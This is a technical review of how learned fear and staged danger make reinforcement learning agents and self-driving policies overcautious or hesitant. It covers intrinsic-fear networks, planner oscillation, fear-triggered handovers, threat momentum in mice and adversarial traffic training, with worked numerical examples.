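Where possible, the safest remedy is to record the reward the rejected option would have given. *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* predicts that this information makes learners more willing to take risks, and providing it halved the gap in the experiment with changing options. A system that halts the machine usually can't collect this information, but one that only warns a human operator often can, because the operator may carry on and reveal whether the danger was real.

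### Forced exploration, optimism and demonstrations

The most direct alternative is to make the learner try what it avoids. Prasad (2026), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested this in a grid where a valuable goal lay behind a corridor lined with lava and a goal worth 15% as much lay in the open. Ordinary agents chose the valuable goal 73% of the time. Agents trained with a strong penalty for having a threat in view, set by hand rather than learned, never chose it. After Prasad removed the penalty and continued training, these agents chose it only 20% of the time.

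Offering a reward for reaching the risky route failed because the agents never went there to collect it. Prasad instead penalised the safe route and gradually reduced that penalty to zero. In later tests without the penalty, the agents chose the valuable goal 93% of the time, more often than agents that had never learned to avoid the risky route. The treated agents may therefore have learned to avoid the safe route as well as to accept the risky one. This does no harm here because the risky route is better, but the same treatment could make an agent take needless risks where the safe route is better.

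Unguided exploration can be worse. In another of Prasad's grids, an agent rewarded for seeking novelty succeeded in only 6% of episodes because it kept walking into lava, while ordinary agents always succeeded. Random tries are also unsuitable when failures do serious damage. If the risky option led to a crash half the time, a learner that tried it on one choice in 20 would crash about once every 40 choices for as long as it kept exploring. Random tries are easier to justify in a simulator or at low speed, where a failure does little damage.

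A second remedy is to start with optimistic values. Suppose the learner in the worked example starts as though it had already received two rewards of +3. Its running total would have to fall from 6 to −1 before it gave up, and the chance of this is q⁷, or about 1.4%, compared with 54% after one forced try. The drawback is that if the option always gives −1, the learner needs seven failures to abandon it instead of one, which means six extra crashes if each failure is a crash. The optimism also fades as real results accumulate, so it won't help an agent whose environment becomes safer years later.

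Demonstrations can show that an avoided action is safe without making the learner take the first risk. Their benefit depends on what the learner can infer from them, as the bee experiments showed. In the third experiment, more than 15% of trapped people whose partner followed a different faulty rule copied that rule, so they missed a different set of bees. Machines can also fail to learn from another agent's experience. Schulz describes earlier work by Ostrovski and colleagues in which one agent learned a task from its own experience, while a second agent with the same design failed to learn it from the same data. An action may also be safe only for the demonstrator. A skilled driver can show that a narrow gap is passable, but a learner that steers less accurately may still hit something.

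## Agents with a learned fear of danger

A learner that avoids whatever it was punished for gets no new evidence about it, which can keep the learner too cautious but can also make it reckless. Once an agent stops experiencing catastrophes, it can forget them and then repeat them. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in simple games in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. Their remedy was a second network that predicts imminent catastrophe, and they called its output fear. Later researchers use the word in much the same way, for a number that steers an agent away from certain states or makes it hand over control. If that number is too high, the agent avoids harmless states, and if it rises and falls too easily, the agent may hesitate.

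### How success erases the memory of failure

Lipton and colleagues studied the *deep Q-network* (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value of each action in the current state. All the estimates depend on the same parameters, so training on safe states can alter the estimates for dangerous ones. A table with a separate entry for every state would avoid this problem, because each entry changes only when the agent visits that state.

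A DQN usually trains on random samples from a store of recent experience. Suppose the store holds the last 10,000 steps and the agent crashes once every 500 steps, which puts 20 crashes in the store. If the agent stops crashing, the store will contain no crashes 10,000 steps later, and nothing in the training data will discourage the moves that caused them. A harsher penalty for crashing makes no difference once the examples are gone. Keeping all past experience only slows the loss, because crashes become an ever smaller share of the store.

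In the game Adventure Seeker, the agent stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1. Each move takes it about 0.01 to the left or right, with some random noise. Its reward at each step equals its position, so it earns more higher up, but if it goes past 1 it falls off and the episode ends. The DQN soon learned to turn back before the edge, but with further training it began to move right every time and fell off. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the DQN's rate of catastrophes settled at a constant level above zero.

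Forgetting is still a problem for agents trained to be safe. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025) tested simulated walking robots that lost a leg. An agent trained under a safety limit forgot more of its earlier skills than one trained with a method that protects the parameters most important for earlier tasks. The second agent ignored safety to earn more reward until the researchers changed its reward function. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) found a similar conflict among more methods, which tended to reduce either safety violations or forgetting while increasing the other. Both papers measure the loss of earlier skills in general, rather than whether agents forget catastrophes specifically.

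### A network that predicts catastrophe

Lipton and colleagues' fear network estimates the probability, F, that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps, called the *fear radius*. After each catastrophe, the software adds the states within that radius to a permanent store of danger states, and earlier states from the same episode to a store of safe ones. The network always trains on equal numbers from each store, even after the agent rarely encounters danger states.

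The agent still learns action values as before, but with a penalty. Leaving out the discount on future rewards, the value of each action moves towards

> reward + value of the best next action − λ × F(next state)

where λ, the *fear factor*, sets the size of the penalty. If the next state offers a future value of 10, the fear network gives it a 30% chance of catastrophe and λ is 5, the penalty is 1.5 and the state counts as worth 8.5. The researchers raised λ gradually from zero, because large penalties made training unstable when they applied them from the start.

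| Game | Fear radius | λ | Result with the fear network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adventure Seeker | 5 | 40 | stopped falling within 14 runs |
| Cart-Pole | 20 | not stated | far fewer failures |
| Seaquest (Atari) | 5 | 0.5 | higher reward, about as many lives lost |
| Asteroids (Atari) | 5 | 0.5 | higher reward, fewer lives lost |
| Freeway (Atari) | 5 | 0.5 | learned to cross the road, where the DQN never scored |

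When Lipton and colleagues instead trained an ordinary DQN more often on catastrophic states, it did no better than before. They suspect that an agent needs warning some distance ahead of the catastrophe. Results from Cart-Pole support this. In the runs that went badly with a fear radius of 5, the fear network gave a warning only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. In successful runs it often gave probabilities between 0.1 and 0.5, which may have helped the agent distinguish slight danger from certain danger.

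Training on equal numbers of danger and safe states also inflates the base rate of danger, as it did in the factory. Suppose 1 state in 100 on the agent's usual path precedes a catastrophe. Equal sampling multiplies the odds of danger by 99, so a state with a true risk of 1% gets an F of about 50% and half the full penalty. The inflation grows as the agent improves, because danger states become rarer in its experience but remain half of the training data. Lowering λ doesn't undo this, because it shrinks the penalties for certain and slight danger by the same proportion.

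The researchers prove that the penalty costs little reward if the best policy rarely goes near danger. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let ε be the largest share of its time that the best policy spends in danger states. An agent that learns the best policy for the penalised rewards then loses at most

> λ × ε

of average reward per step. The proof is short. The original best policy would pay a penalty of at most λ on at most a share ε of its steps, so the penalties lower its average by at most λ × ε. The new policy does at least as well once penalties are counted, and its real reward can only be higher than its penalised one.

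With λ at 0.5 and ε at 1%, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. With λ at 40, as in Adventure Seeker, it could be as much as 0.4. If ε also rises to 2.5%, the agent could lose all its reward, so the bound no longer guarantees any.

### When protection becomes avoidance

In Adventure Seeker, too large a fear radius would make the agent give up reward unnecessarily. The agent moves about 0.01 per step, so a radius of 5 steps marks roughly the last 0.05 of the hill as dangerous, and the agent can still earn about 0.95 per step. A radius of 30 would mark everything above 0.7 and below 0.3. An agent that stayed out of those areas would earn at most 0.7 per step, about a quarter less, even though it could have gone higher and still turned back in time. The bound would no longer guarantee a small loss, because the best policy would spend nearly all its time in the area marked as dangerous.

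A radius above 50 would cover the whole hill and could lead to something worse than avoidance. If the fear network rated every position as certain danger, the agent would receive a net penalty of at least 39 at each step, while a fall would bring a similar penalty only once. By the formula, the agent should then jump off immediately.

Too large a fear factor λ can keep an agent from taking a useful route. Suppose an agent must pass through five states with an F of 0.1 each to collect a reward of 1. The total penalty is 0.5 × λ, so the trip is worthwhile only if λ is below 2. An agent with a λ of 0.5 makes the trip, but one with a λ of 40 never does. If the fear network's base rate is inflated by a factor of 99, the real risk in each state is only about 0.1%.

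*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) reports this kind of avoidance in a related method, which maximises reward while keeping safety violations below a limit. As the researchers tightened the limit, the agent failed less often but became more conservative. At the tightest limit, 0.01, it learned nothing about its task and did not move. The researchers attribute this to heavy penalties early in training, which left a bias the agent could not overcome. Resetting a DQN partway through training, a known way to remove such biases, led to many more failures.

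Whether a larger penalty makes an agent more cautious also depends on how the agent learns. *TAP* (2026) studied agents that could check for danger before acting. Multiplying their penalties by 4 or 8 barely helped, and most episodes in the risky setting still ended in a violation. The training method, GRPO, scores each attempt by how far its reward is from the group's average, divided by the group's spread. If seven of eight attempts earn 1 and the eighth earns −1, the failure scores −2.65. If the penalty is −8 instead, the failure's distance from the average and the group's spread grow by the same factor, so the score is still −2.65.

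### Switching, stalling and looping

Besides steadily avoiding danger, an agent can also hesitate. In *The Irrational Machine*, Howard (2025) catalogues 14 faulty patterns, called neuroses, in an agent that plans routes across a grid. Most of them arise when two plans score almost the same and the planner replans from scratch at every step.

In a *flip-flop*, the agent keeps changing its first move although nothing around it has changed. Suppose it gives two corridors to the goal estimated scores of 10.0 and 10.1 and prefers the lower score. Rounding, sensor noise or a fading penalty on the last square can shift these estimates by 0.2 between plans. Each shift can reverse their order, making the agent turn around at the entrance. This can happen without failure data, but learned fear can create a near-tie between routes of very different lengths. If a bad memory adds 6 to the score of a 10-step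 route, that route ties with a safe one of 16 steps.

*Paralysis* can begin with the same near-tie. Suppose the planner assigns a penalty of 0.2 to starting to move and 0.1 to waiting one more cycle, and considers only the current cycle. Waiting has the lower penalty every time, so the agent keeps waiting, and after 100 cycles it has accumulated a penalty of 10 to avoid one of 0.2.

*Policy oscillation* comes from changes in how heavily the agent weighs risk. In Howard's example, the risk weight jumps after a threat cue, such as a glimpse of something dangerous, and then decays. Suppose a short route has 10 steps and 3 units of risk, and a long route has 22 steps and no risk. Each unit of risk adds the current risk weight to the route's penalty. A harmless shadow on the first square of the short route raises the weight from 1 to 5, and it falls to 3 one step later.

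| Where the agent is | Risk weight | Cost of short route | Cost of long route | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the fork | 1 | 10 + 3 × 1 = 13 | 22 | enter the short route |
| One step in, sees the shadow | 5 | 9 + 3 × 5 = 24 | 23 | go back |
| At the fork | 3 | 10 + 3 × 3 = 19 | 22 | enter the short route |
| One step in, sees the shadow | 5 | 9 + 3 × 5 = 24 | 23 | go back |

The agent can repeat the last two moves indefinitely. It would have reached the goal if its risk weight had stayed low or stayed high, although the high weight would have sent it by a longer route.

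An agent can also loop when its fear values are constant and it does no planning. Howard gives the example of an agent that always moves to the neighbouring square with the lowest fear value. Square A has a value of 0.1, and its neighbours have values of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, so the agent moves from A to the square with 0.3, called B. B's other neighbours both have values of 0.4, so the agent returns to A and alternates between A and B forever.

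The loop depends only on the order of the fear values. Halving them all would not break it, so correcting an inflated base rate would not help. Forbidding the agent to undo its last move would break the loop, because the agent would have to move from B to one of the squares with a fear value of 0.4. If the rule allowed the agent to stand still, it would stay at A, where the fear value is lowest.

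### Detours around bad memories

Of the fears he describes, Howard fully simulated only one, which he calls phobic avoidance. The agent lived on a 10-by-10 grid with rocks and several squares of food. It could see all the food but couldn't tell which squares were poisonous. When it became hungry, a standard route-finding algorithm chose a path to food. If the food turned out to be poisonous or missing, the agent stored a trail of bad memory on the grid, which added a penalty to later paths through those squares. Eaten food reappeared in random places, so a memory could outlast the danger that caused it.

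The paper shows two decisions. In one, the agent took 12 moves to reach food that it could have reached in 10. In the other, it took 5 moves to reach one food square when another was only 4 moves away. These routes are 20% and 25% longer than the shorter alternatives, which is modest for what the paper's abstract calls "long detours". The agent didn't waver in either case, so these are examples of possible overcaution, not hesitation.

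The published costs explain only one of the two decisions. In the 5-move case, the chosen path had a memory total of 1.578, which added 2.761 to its cost, or about 1.75 per unit. At that rate, the 4-move path, with a memory total of 2.308, would have cost about 8.0, against 7.8 for the chosen path. In the 12-move case, memory added about 1.62 per unit. The direct path would have cost about 19.4 and the detour 20.2, so the agent should have taken the direct path. The penalty may not be proportional to the memory total, but Howard doesn't say so.

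These two moments come from one author's simulation and are not evidence about robots in use. The paper doesn't report how often the agent made such detours, or compare it with an agent without bad memories. It illustrates the other patterns with diagrams and small examples. Its claims that these patterns occur in real robots are plausible, but it provides no records of them.

### Remedies that leave the fear in place

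Howard's remedies for hesitation are simple, and most combine the same three rules. The agent commits to a plan for a few steps before reconsidering. It changes plans only if the new one is better by a clear margin. It smooths the risk weight over time, so a brief cue cannot change it abruptly.

In the flip-flop example, a required gain of 0.5 would stop the agent from switching over differences of 0.2. In the shadow example, smoothing might let the weight rise only a quarter of the way, from 1 to 2. The rest of the short route would then cost 9 + 3 × 2 = 15, which is below 23, so the agent would continue past the shadow. Fixing paralysis requires an extra rule that makes the agent take the best safe step after waiting for a fixed time.

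All of these rules slow the response to real danger, so Howard allows exceptions. The agent may break its commitment if it observes something new that matters, if another plan is much better, or if the predicted risk exceeds a safety limit. The last exception relies on the same risk estimate that may be too high. If the agent's fear is inflated, the predicted risk would often exceed the limit, and the agent would keep abandoning its commitments. Howard describes how to measure whether the remedies work but gives no results.

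He himself argues that these remedies treat symptoms. Committing to a route stops an agent from dithering between two, but an agent that has learned to fear the shorter one will now take the detour without hesitation. Small delays can also add up to a late arrival even if each is below every detector's threshold.

Howard proposes finding such failures with an evolutionary search that generates maps and disturbances, keeps those that make the agent behave worst, and varies them further. Engineers would then add simple rules to control the agent and retrain it on the collected failures. This retraining could create another skewed training set, so he would keep the ordinary training objective and accept a repair only if performance on normal tasks does not fall. He has not yet reported a test of the proposal.

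### A fear signal that calls for help

A fear signal can also decide who is in control. In August 2026, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, described a driving system called SAGE that hands control to an expert when its fear signal is high. The expert may be a person, a set of rules or another trained policy. SAGE learns to predict what will happen next and calculates

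> fear = β × predicted safety cost + (1 − β) × uncertainty of the prediction

where β, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two. The threshold for a handover falls when recent predictions have been wrong, which the researchers call curiosity. (In the trap experiment by Shahid, a curiosity reward encouraged exploration, whereas here curiosity makes the system ask for help sooner.)

Suppose β is 0.5, the predicted probability of a violation is 10% and the uncertainty is 0.7, which gives a fear of 0.4. Suppose also that the threshold ranges from 0.3 to 0.6. At this level of fear, the expert might take over on an unfamiliar road, where the threshold has fallen to 0.36, but not on a familiar one, where it is 0.57. Unfamiliarity can therefore make a takeover more likely both by raising the fear and by lowering the threshold.

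Once the expert has control, it keeps control for a short time, even if fear drops immediately. Hu and colleagues included this rule, another form of Howard's commitment rule, to prevent rapid switching. SAGE then learns from the expert's actions, giving more weight to those it estimates are better than its own. Fear also acts as a penalty in training. The penalty automatically grows when average fear is above a target and shrinks when it is below, so an agent that has become safe can become less cautious.

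In one simulated test, the researchers moved the system to a new route after 1,000 episodes. Its fear and handovers rose immediately, then fell as it adapted. The researchers also tested the system without an expert on 100 held-out scenarios from recorded traffic, both as recorded and with other vehicles changed to drive more dangerously. SAC is a standard reinforcement learning method, and FNI-RL is an earlier method that also uses a fear signal.

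| Method | Success, ordinary traffic | Collisions, ordinary traffic | Success, dangerous traffic | Collisions, dangerous traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 71.0% | 21.2% | 46.8% | 43.8% |
| FNI-RL | 83.8% | 12.4% | 63.8% | 29.0% |
| SAGE | 88.4% | 8.8% | 79.6% | 13.2% |

SAGE's results in ordinary traffic show no sign of serious overcaution. If it had avoided collisions by stalling, more of its drives should have ended with neither success nor a collision, but only 2.8% did, compared with 7.8% for SAC. Its average speed was about 5% lower than SAC's. Some of these other failures were probably cars leaving the road, so a drop in those could hide a few extra stalls. SAGE also had help from an expert in training, which gave it an advantage over SAC.

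In tests, a small wheeled robot became less overcautious with practice. When another vehicle cut across the robot's path, the expert usually stopped abruptly. The robot copied this at first, but over nine rounds of practice and retraining it learned to steer behind the other vehicle and made fewer unnecessary stops. It reached its goal in all 20 trials in each of four layouts.

Hu and colleagues warn that the fear signal may be badly calibrated when sensors fail or a situation is very unusual, which could cause late or unnecessary handovers. They also say expert control may make early training more conservative. They don't count the unnecessary handovers, though that count would show whether the signal itself is overcautious.

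*Brain-SAD* (Rong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses fear to choose between a policy for regular driving and one for emergency braking. The paper criticises earlier systems, including FNI-RL, for giving similar states the same fear whatever the agent is about to do. A car close ahead may be driving straight on or about to turn across the lane, and only the turn calls for braking. Brain-SAD therefore simulates how the surrounding vehicles might move next and calculates fear from that. Howard's bad memories have a simple form of the fault the paper criticises, since a square keeps its penalty even after the poison has gone.

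### Mice that expect danger in a new place

Most of these fear signals estimate the danger of a particular state or action. After repeated trauma, people and animals may also expect danger in places unrelated to the trauma. *A computational model for learning from repeated traumatic experiences under uncertainty* (Kaye, Rao and colleagues, 2023) explains this with a quantity called threat momentum, and proposes it as part of a theory of post-traumatic stress disorder.

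An ordinary learning model keeps a separate expected threat for each place and moves it towards what happens there. The momentum model adds one term. Leaving out a decay constant, it is

> new threat = old threat + α × (shock − old threat) + f × momentum

where α is the learning rate and f is a scaling constant. Momentum builds up when recent events in any place have been worse than expected, and falls when they have been better. If momentum is 0.2 and f is 1, a mouse that enters a new cage soon expects a threat of 0.2 there, although nothing bad has happened in it. The ordinary model would still predict zero.

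To test this, the researchers gave 17 mice 15 unpredictable foot shocks during a 90-minute session, and gave another 18 mice none. Five days later, every mouse received a single shock in a different cage, where the sights, sounds, smells and floor were also different. The mice with earlier shocks froze much more in the new cage. The momentum model described behaviour better for 14 of the 17 mice with earlier shocks, and the ordinary model did so for 17 of the 18 others. The comparison penalised extra parameters, so the ordinary model, which is simpler, was bound to do well for mice with no effects of earlier shocks to carry over.

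This is modest evidence for momentum specifically, because the ordinary model cannot carry threat from one cage to another, and almost any model that can would fit the stressed mice better. The mice might instead have treated the two cages as partly alike. Kaye and colleagues did find that momentum fitted better than a model in which mice estimate the overall rate of attacks. They also acknowledge that the parameters' exact values are hard to estimate from mice that received either 15 shocks or none.

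In simulations, threat momentum improved predictions when attacks came in clusters, because one attack then made another more likely. When attacks were independent, the best amount of momentum was zero. Momentum may also explain why exposure therapy can fail. In the model, safe visits to the place of the trauma reduce momentum, but small unrelated stresses can build it up again and raise the expected threat there.

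Howard's risk weight is the closest of these machine signals to threat momentum, because a cue in one place makes the system weigh risk more heavily everywhere. The fear network of Lipton and colleagues lacks this effect, since a catastrophe changes its ratings of other states only through further training, and mainly for states that look similar. An engineer could add a momentum term to such a system, but a series of failures in one place might then make it too cautious in new places.

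The likeness is limited to that equation. Kaye and colleagues fitted their model to freezing in mice and do not apply it to machines. Even for people, the model omits much of the disorder, including the emotional numbing that can follow repeated trauma. The researchers inferred momentum from behaviour and have not identified its basis in the brain, whereas an engineer can read an agent's stored risk weight and reset it to 1.

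## Driving policies trained on staged collisions

Developers of self-driving cars already do something like what Howard proposes by training driving policies on failures they provoke on purpose. Crashes are so rare in recorded traffic that a policy learns little about them from ordinary logs, and developers can't let it crash on public roads. They therefore stage dangers in a simulator, where another car cuts in or turns across the simulated car's path.

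Some researchers warn that training on staged collisions makes a car drive too slowly or too little. The evidence suggests this can happen, but that it depends less on how much danger the car meets than on whether the car could have avoided the danger. All the evidence comes from simulation, mostly from scenes rebuilt from recorded traffic, so it doesn't show what would happen on a real road.

### Traffic that aims for a crash

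Much of this work builds on *closed-loop adversarial training*. Later researchers usually compare their methods with the version developed in *CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023). *CAT* replayed 500 nine-second scenes of real traffic in the MetaDrive simulator and turned one other car in each scene into an attacker.

A program that predicts traffic proposes 32 paths the attacker might plausibly take, each with a probability. The software compares every path with the learner's last five drives through the same scene and gives it the score

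> probability of the path × sum over the five drives of (probability of the drive × 0.99^k)

where k is the number of tenths of a second before the two cars collide. A drive without a collision adds nothing. Suppose the five drives are equally likely. A path with a probability of 10% that hits the learner in four of them after 4 seconds scores 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.67, or 0.054. A path with a probability of 30% that hits it in only one, after 2 seconds, scores 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.82, or 0.049. The attacker takes the first path.

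The learner then drives through the altered scene, learns from the result, and adds the new drive to its record. The loop is closed because the attacks change as the policy improves, and this requires a fast generator. An earlier method took about 153 seconds per scene, or nearly 18 days for 10,000 scenes, while CAT takes about 3.3 seconds, or a little over nine hours.

Zhang and colleagues trained policies in four ways and tested them on 100 new scenes, with and without attacks. *Route completion* is the average share of the route the car covers.

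| Training | Completion, ordinary traffic | Crashes, ordinary traffic | Completion, under attack | Crashes, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 72.9% | 19.9% | 63.5% | 43.3% |
| Attacks by a fixed rule | 62.4% | 15.6% | 56.7% | 30.3% |
| Attacks prepared in advance | 68.9% | 17.2% | 63.5% | 37.0% |
| Closed-loop attacks (CAT) | 72.5% | 13.4% | 67.6% | 28.2% |

(The two figures of 63.5% match to the second decimal, as do their spreads across runs, so one may be a copying error.)

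The fixed rule bends the attacker's path through points on the learner's own route. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting policy "over-conservative" because it completed about ten percentage points less of its route in ordinary traffic. The closed-loop policy crashed even less often and lost almost no route completion. Both policies trained under attack, so staged danger alone can't explain the difference.

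CAT scores a path by how plausible it is and how likely it is to cause a crash, but not by whether the learner could have avoided the crash.

### When every action ends in a crash

Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, argue that policies become too cautious because of unavoidable collisions. If the car crashes whatever it does, every action earns about the same penalty, so the policy gets no useful signal about how to avoid the crash and, they say, collapses into overly conservative driving.

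A worked example with invented distances shows which parts of this argument hold. In the reward that Zhang and colleagues used, the car earns one point for each metre of progress and loses one point for hitting a vehicle. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, the scene has 8 seconds left, and a collision would end the scene.

| What the car does | Ordinary traffic | Avoidable attack | Attack with no escape at normal speed |
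|---|---|---|---|
| Goes on | 80 | 19 | 19 |
| Brakes when the attacker turns in | 50 | 50 | 16 |
| Swerves when the attacker turns in | 70 | 70 | 18 |
| Crawls from the start | 20 | 20 | 20 |

(In ordinary traffic, the second and third rows describe braking or swerving for no reason.)

Under an avoidable attack, swerving scores 51 points more than driving on, so training strongly favors swerving. In the last column, driving on, braking and swerving score within three points of each other. Driving on scores slightly higher than the other two because the car travels farther before the impact.

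Equal penalties therefore explain why the policy learns nothing about avoiding the crash, but not why it would become cautious. For that, caution has to earn a higher reward than the alternatives. The crawling car does so badly in ordinary traffic that it would normally never be the best choice, but it survives the last attack because it never reaches the place where the attacker crosses.

Suppose the policy can't tell an attack from ordinary traffic until it is too late, and a share s of its scenes are attacks with no escape. Driving on earns an average of 80 − 61 × s points and crawling always earns 20, so crawling is better only if more than 98% of the scenes are such attacks. If the penalty for a collision were 100 points instead of 1, that threshold would fall to 37.5%. A drift into caution thus depends on the share of inescapable attacks and the size of the penalty, much as the factory's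 needless halts depended on the base rate and the penalty for a miss. In a closed loop the drift might also reverse, because the attacker would start aiming at the crawling car.

Mei and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Feng and colleagues for the claim that unavoidable attacks damage normal driving. Mei and colleagues do not measure whether policies become more cautious in their own experiments, since they report no driving speeds.

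### Attacks that leave a way out

Their remedy is to limit what the generator may do:

> find the attack that gives the current policy the lowest return, provided that some policy could still earn at least a set minimum

Nobody can try every policy, so a rule-based expert driver stands in for all of them. It has access to every other car's future path. It brakes for threats from the front or side, and accelerates away from a threat behind if the road ahead is clear. An attack counts as avoidable if the expert completes at least 85% of the route without a collision. The 85% requirement rules out attacks that a car can avoid only by driving very slowly.

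The check can misjudge whether a learner could escape an attack. The expert steers along its lane, so it would fail to escape an attack that a car could avoid only by swerving. It also has information about the future, so it may survive attacks that a learner could not, because the learner has to wait for the other car to turn.

Mei and colleagues used the expert's verdicts to retrain the generator on pairs of paths from the same scene, one avoidable and one not. They trained it to make the avoidable path more likely relative to the other. The number of unavoidable paths fell from 606 to 20, while the attacks remained about as dangerous, with an average minimum time to collision of 0.58 seconds before and after retraining.

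Those 606 paths were about 4% of all the paths the original generator proposed. Their share among the attacks the learner faced may have been higher, because the attacker picks paths likely to cause a crash. Even so, 4% is far below the shares that make crawling worthwhile in the example above.

A second change makes the policy practise harder scenes more often. A separate network estimates the chance, p, that the current policy will get through a scene, and the software weights the scene by 1 − p. A scene with a 30% chance of success therefore comes up seven times as often as one with a 90% chance. This weighting would be a bad idea without the check for avoidability, because scenes with unavoidable collisions would get the greatest weight.

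| Training | Completion, ordinary traffic | Crashes, ordinary traffic | Completion, under attack | Crashes, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 73.7% | 18.7% | 65.8% | 40.3% |
| CAT | 75.7% | 16.0% | 67.7% | 35.8% |
| Avoidable attacks | 77.8% | 14.8% | 70.1% | 33.3% |
| Avoidable attacks, weighted by difficulty | 79.3% | 11.8% | 71.7% | 31.4% |

Making the attacks avoidable raised completion in ordinary traffic by 2.1 points and lowered crashes by 1.2. These gains are about as large as the variation between training runs, so the benefit of this change alone is uncertain. Ordinary CAT training also raised completion compared with training without attacks, which is surprising if unavoidable attacks make a policy timid. Any such effect was too small to show up here.

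The last row is the most informative about skewed training. From halfway through training, the software created a new attack in 90% of episodes, and it favoured scenes the policy was likely to fail. Yet this policy completed more of its route in ordinary traffic than any other. It may still have driven more slowly than necessary, but it can't have been stopping all the time.

### The same attacks and a slower car

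Speeds are available from an earlier experiment by an overlapping team. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, describe a generator called SAGE, which has nothing to do with the handover system of the same name. They trained one copy of a path predictor mainly to cause collisions and another mainly to drive realistically, then mixed the two:

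> parameters = (1 − λ) × realistic copy + λ × aggressive copy

Raising λ from 0 to 1 turns a car that keeps to its lane into one that cuts in sharply, without any retraining. Both copies also learned to prefer paths that stay on the road, so SAGE's attackers broke far fewer rules than CAT's. When attacking replayed drives, SAGE's attackers scored 1.1 on a measure of crossing solid lines, while CAT's scored 9.1.

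The share of training episodes containing an attack rose from 10% at the start to 90% by the halfway point, and the attacks became more aggressive over time. The table gives results in ordinary traffic. Violations include collisions and leaving the road.

| Training | Completion | Collisions | Average speed | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 72% | 23% | 9.03 | 0.50 |
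| CAT | 67% | 18% | 7.21 | 0.50 |
| Attacks by a fixed rule | 63% | 13% | 6.00 | 0.52 |
| SAGE | 77% | 16% | 9.27 | 0.48 |

This is the clearest evidence that staged attacks can make a car overcautious. The CAT-trained car drove 20% slower than the car that had never faced an attack. It had fewer collisions, but the SAGE-trained car had fewer still while driving 29% faster than the CAT-trained one. Most of the CAT-trained car's slowness was therefore unnecessary for safety.

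The car trained on rule-based attacks is harder to judge. It was a third slower than the car trained without attacks, but it had the fewest collisions, and someone who thinks collisions are bad enough might accept that trade. However, it also had the most violations. If each collision counted as one violation, it left the road about 0.39 times per episode, against 0.27 for the car trained only on recorded traffic. The training seems to have replaced some collisions with another kind of accident. Low completion therefore isn't always a sign of timidity, because a car that drives off the road doesn't finish its route either.

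Three groups have measured how CAT changes route completion in ordinary traffic, all using the same simulator and scenes from the same collection of recordings. Zhang and colleagues found that completion fell by 0.4 percentage points, Nie and colleagues that it fell by 5, and Mei and colleagues that it rose by 2. The experiments used different selections of scenes, which may explain some of the disagreement. CAT doesn't reliably make a car cover less of its route, and the only evidence that it makes a car drive more slowly is one set of speed figures.

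SAGE's attacks were more realistic than CAT's and became stronger gradually. The comparison doesn't show which of these differences prevented the slowdown, or whether SAGE simply staged fewer unavoidable collisions.

### From no staged danger to mostly staged danger

Unlike these experiments, *RiskStage* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) varied the share of staged danger while keeping everything else the same. It tested three driving models that plan a path from camera images. The researchers inserted a virtual car into recorded street scenes and rendered what the cameras would have seen. They kept a scene only if the virtual car would have hit the recorded car and the recorded car could have avoided it by changing speed or moving sideways. They found no such escape in 15% of the conflicts when they left out the part of their search that looks for one, and in 1% when they included it.

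The researchers then fine-tuned each model on five mixtures of equal size, in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the examples came from the dangerous version of the training set. Only 549 of the 700 scenes in that version contained an attack, and the rest were ordinary, so the actual shares of attacked scenes were about 0%, 20%, 39%, 59% and 78%.

In the first test, each model planned three seconds ahead, and a plan failed if it ran into another road user. The table shows the percentage of plans that failed.

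| Model | Test scenes | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | with attacks | 19.28 | 17.62 | 18.06 | 17.01 | 16.94 |
| | ordinary | 2.21 | 2.17 | 2.25 | 2.09 | 2.15 |
| VAD | with attacks | 21.37 | 20.02 | 20.02 | 19.84 | 19.53 |
| | ordinary | 2.05 | 1.97 | 1.99 | 1.98 | 1.76 |
| DiffusionDrive | with attacks | 19.08 | 17.87 | 17.75 | 17.18 | 16.71 |
| | ordinary | 1.72 | 1.39 | 1.52 | 1.29 | 1.29 |

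(Like the training set, the test set "with attacks" includes some ordinary scenes, 31 out of 150.)

Models trained on more staged danger generally collided less often under attack, although the largest improvement was only 2.4 percentage points. Usually, about half or more of the improvement came with the first 25% of staged danger. In ordinary scenes, models trained on the 100% mixture also collided slightly less often than models trained without staged danger.

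A low collision rate can't rule out overcaution, since a car that plans to stop at every opportunity rarely hits anything within three seconds. A better check is the distance between the car's planned position after three seconds and where the human driver went. At 10 metres per second, a car that planned to drive a tenth slower would end up 3 metres short. In ordinary scenes, the average error rose by only 0.06 metres from the 0% mixture to the 100% mixture for UniAD and VAD, and fell by 0.03 metres for DiffusionDrive, so none of the models had learned to drive more slowly in general.

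In the second test, the models controlled a simulated car in ten reconstructed scenes. The overall score is route completion multiplied by a measure of how safe and comfortable the plans were.

| Model | Measure | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | score | 0.331 | 0.413 | 0.377 | 0.238 | 0.304 |
| | completion | 0.459 | 0.575 | 0.478 | 0.459 | 0.541 |
| VAD | score | 0.185 | 0.221 | 0.245 | 0.220 | 0.214 |
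| | completion | 0.440 | 0.449 | 0.464 | 0.449 | 0.442 |
| DiffusionDrive | score | 0.297 | 0.306 | 0.348 | 0.295 | 0.295 |
| | completion | 0.379 | 0.374 | 0.416 | 0.385 | 0.388 |

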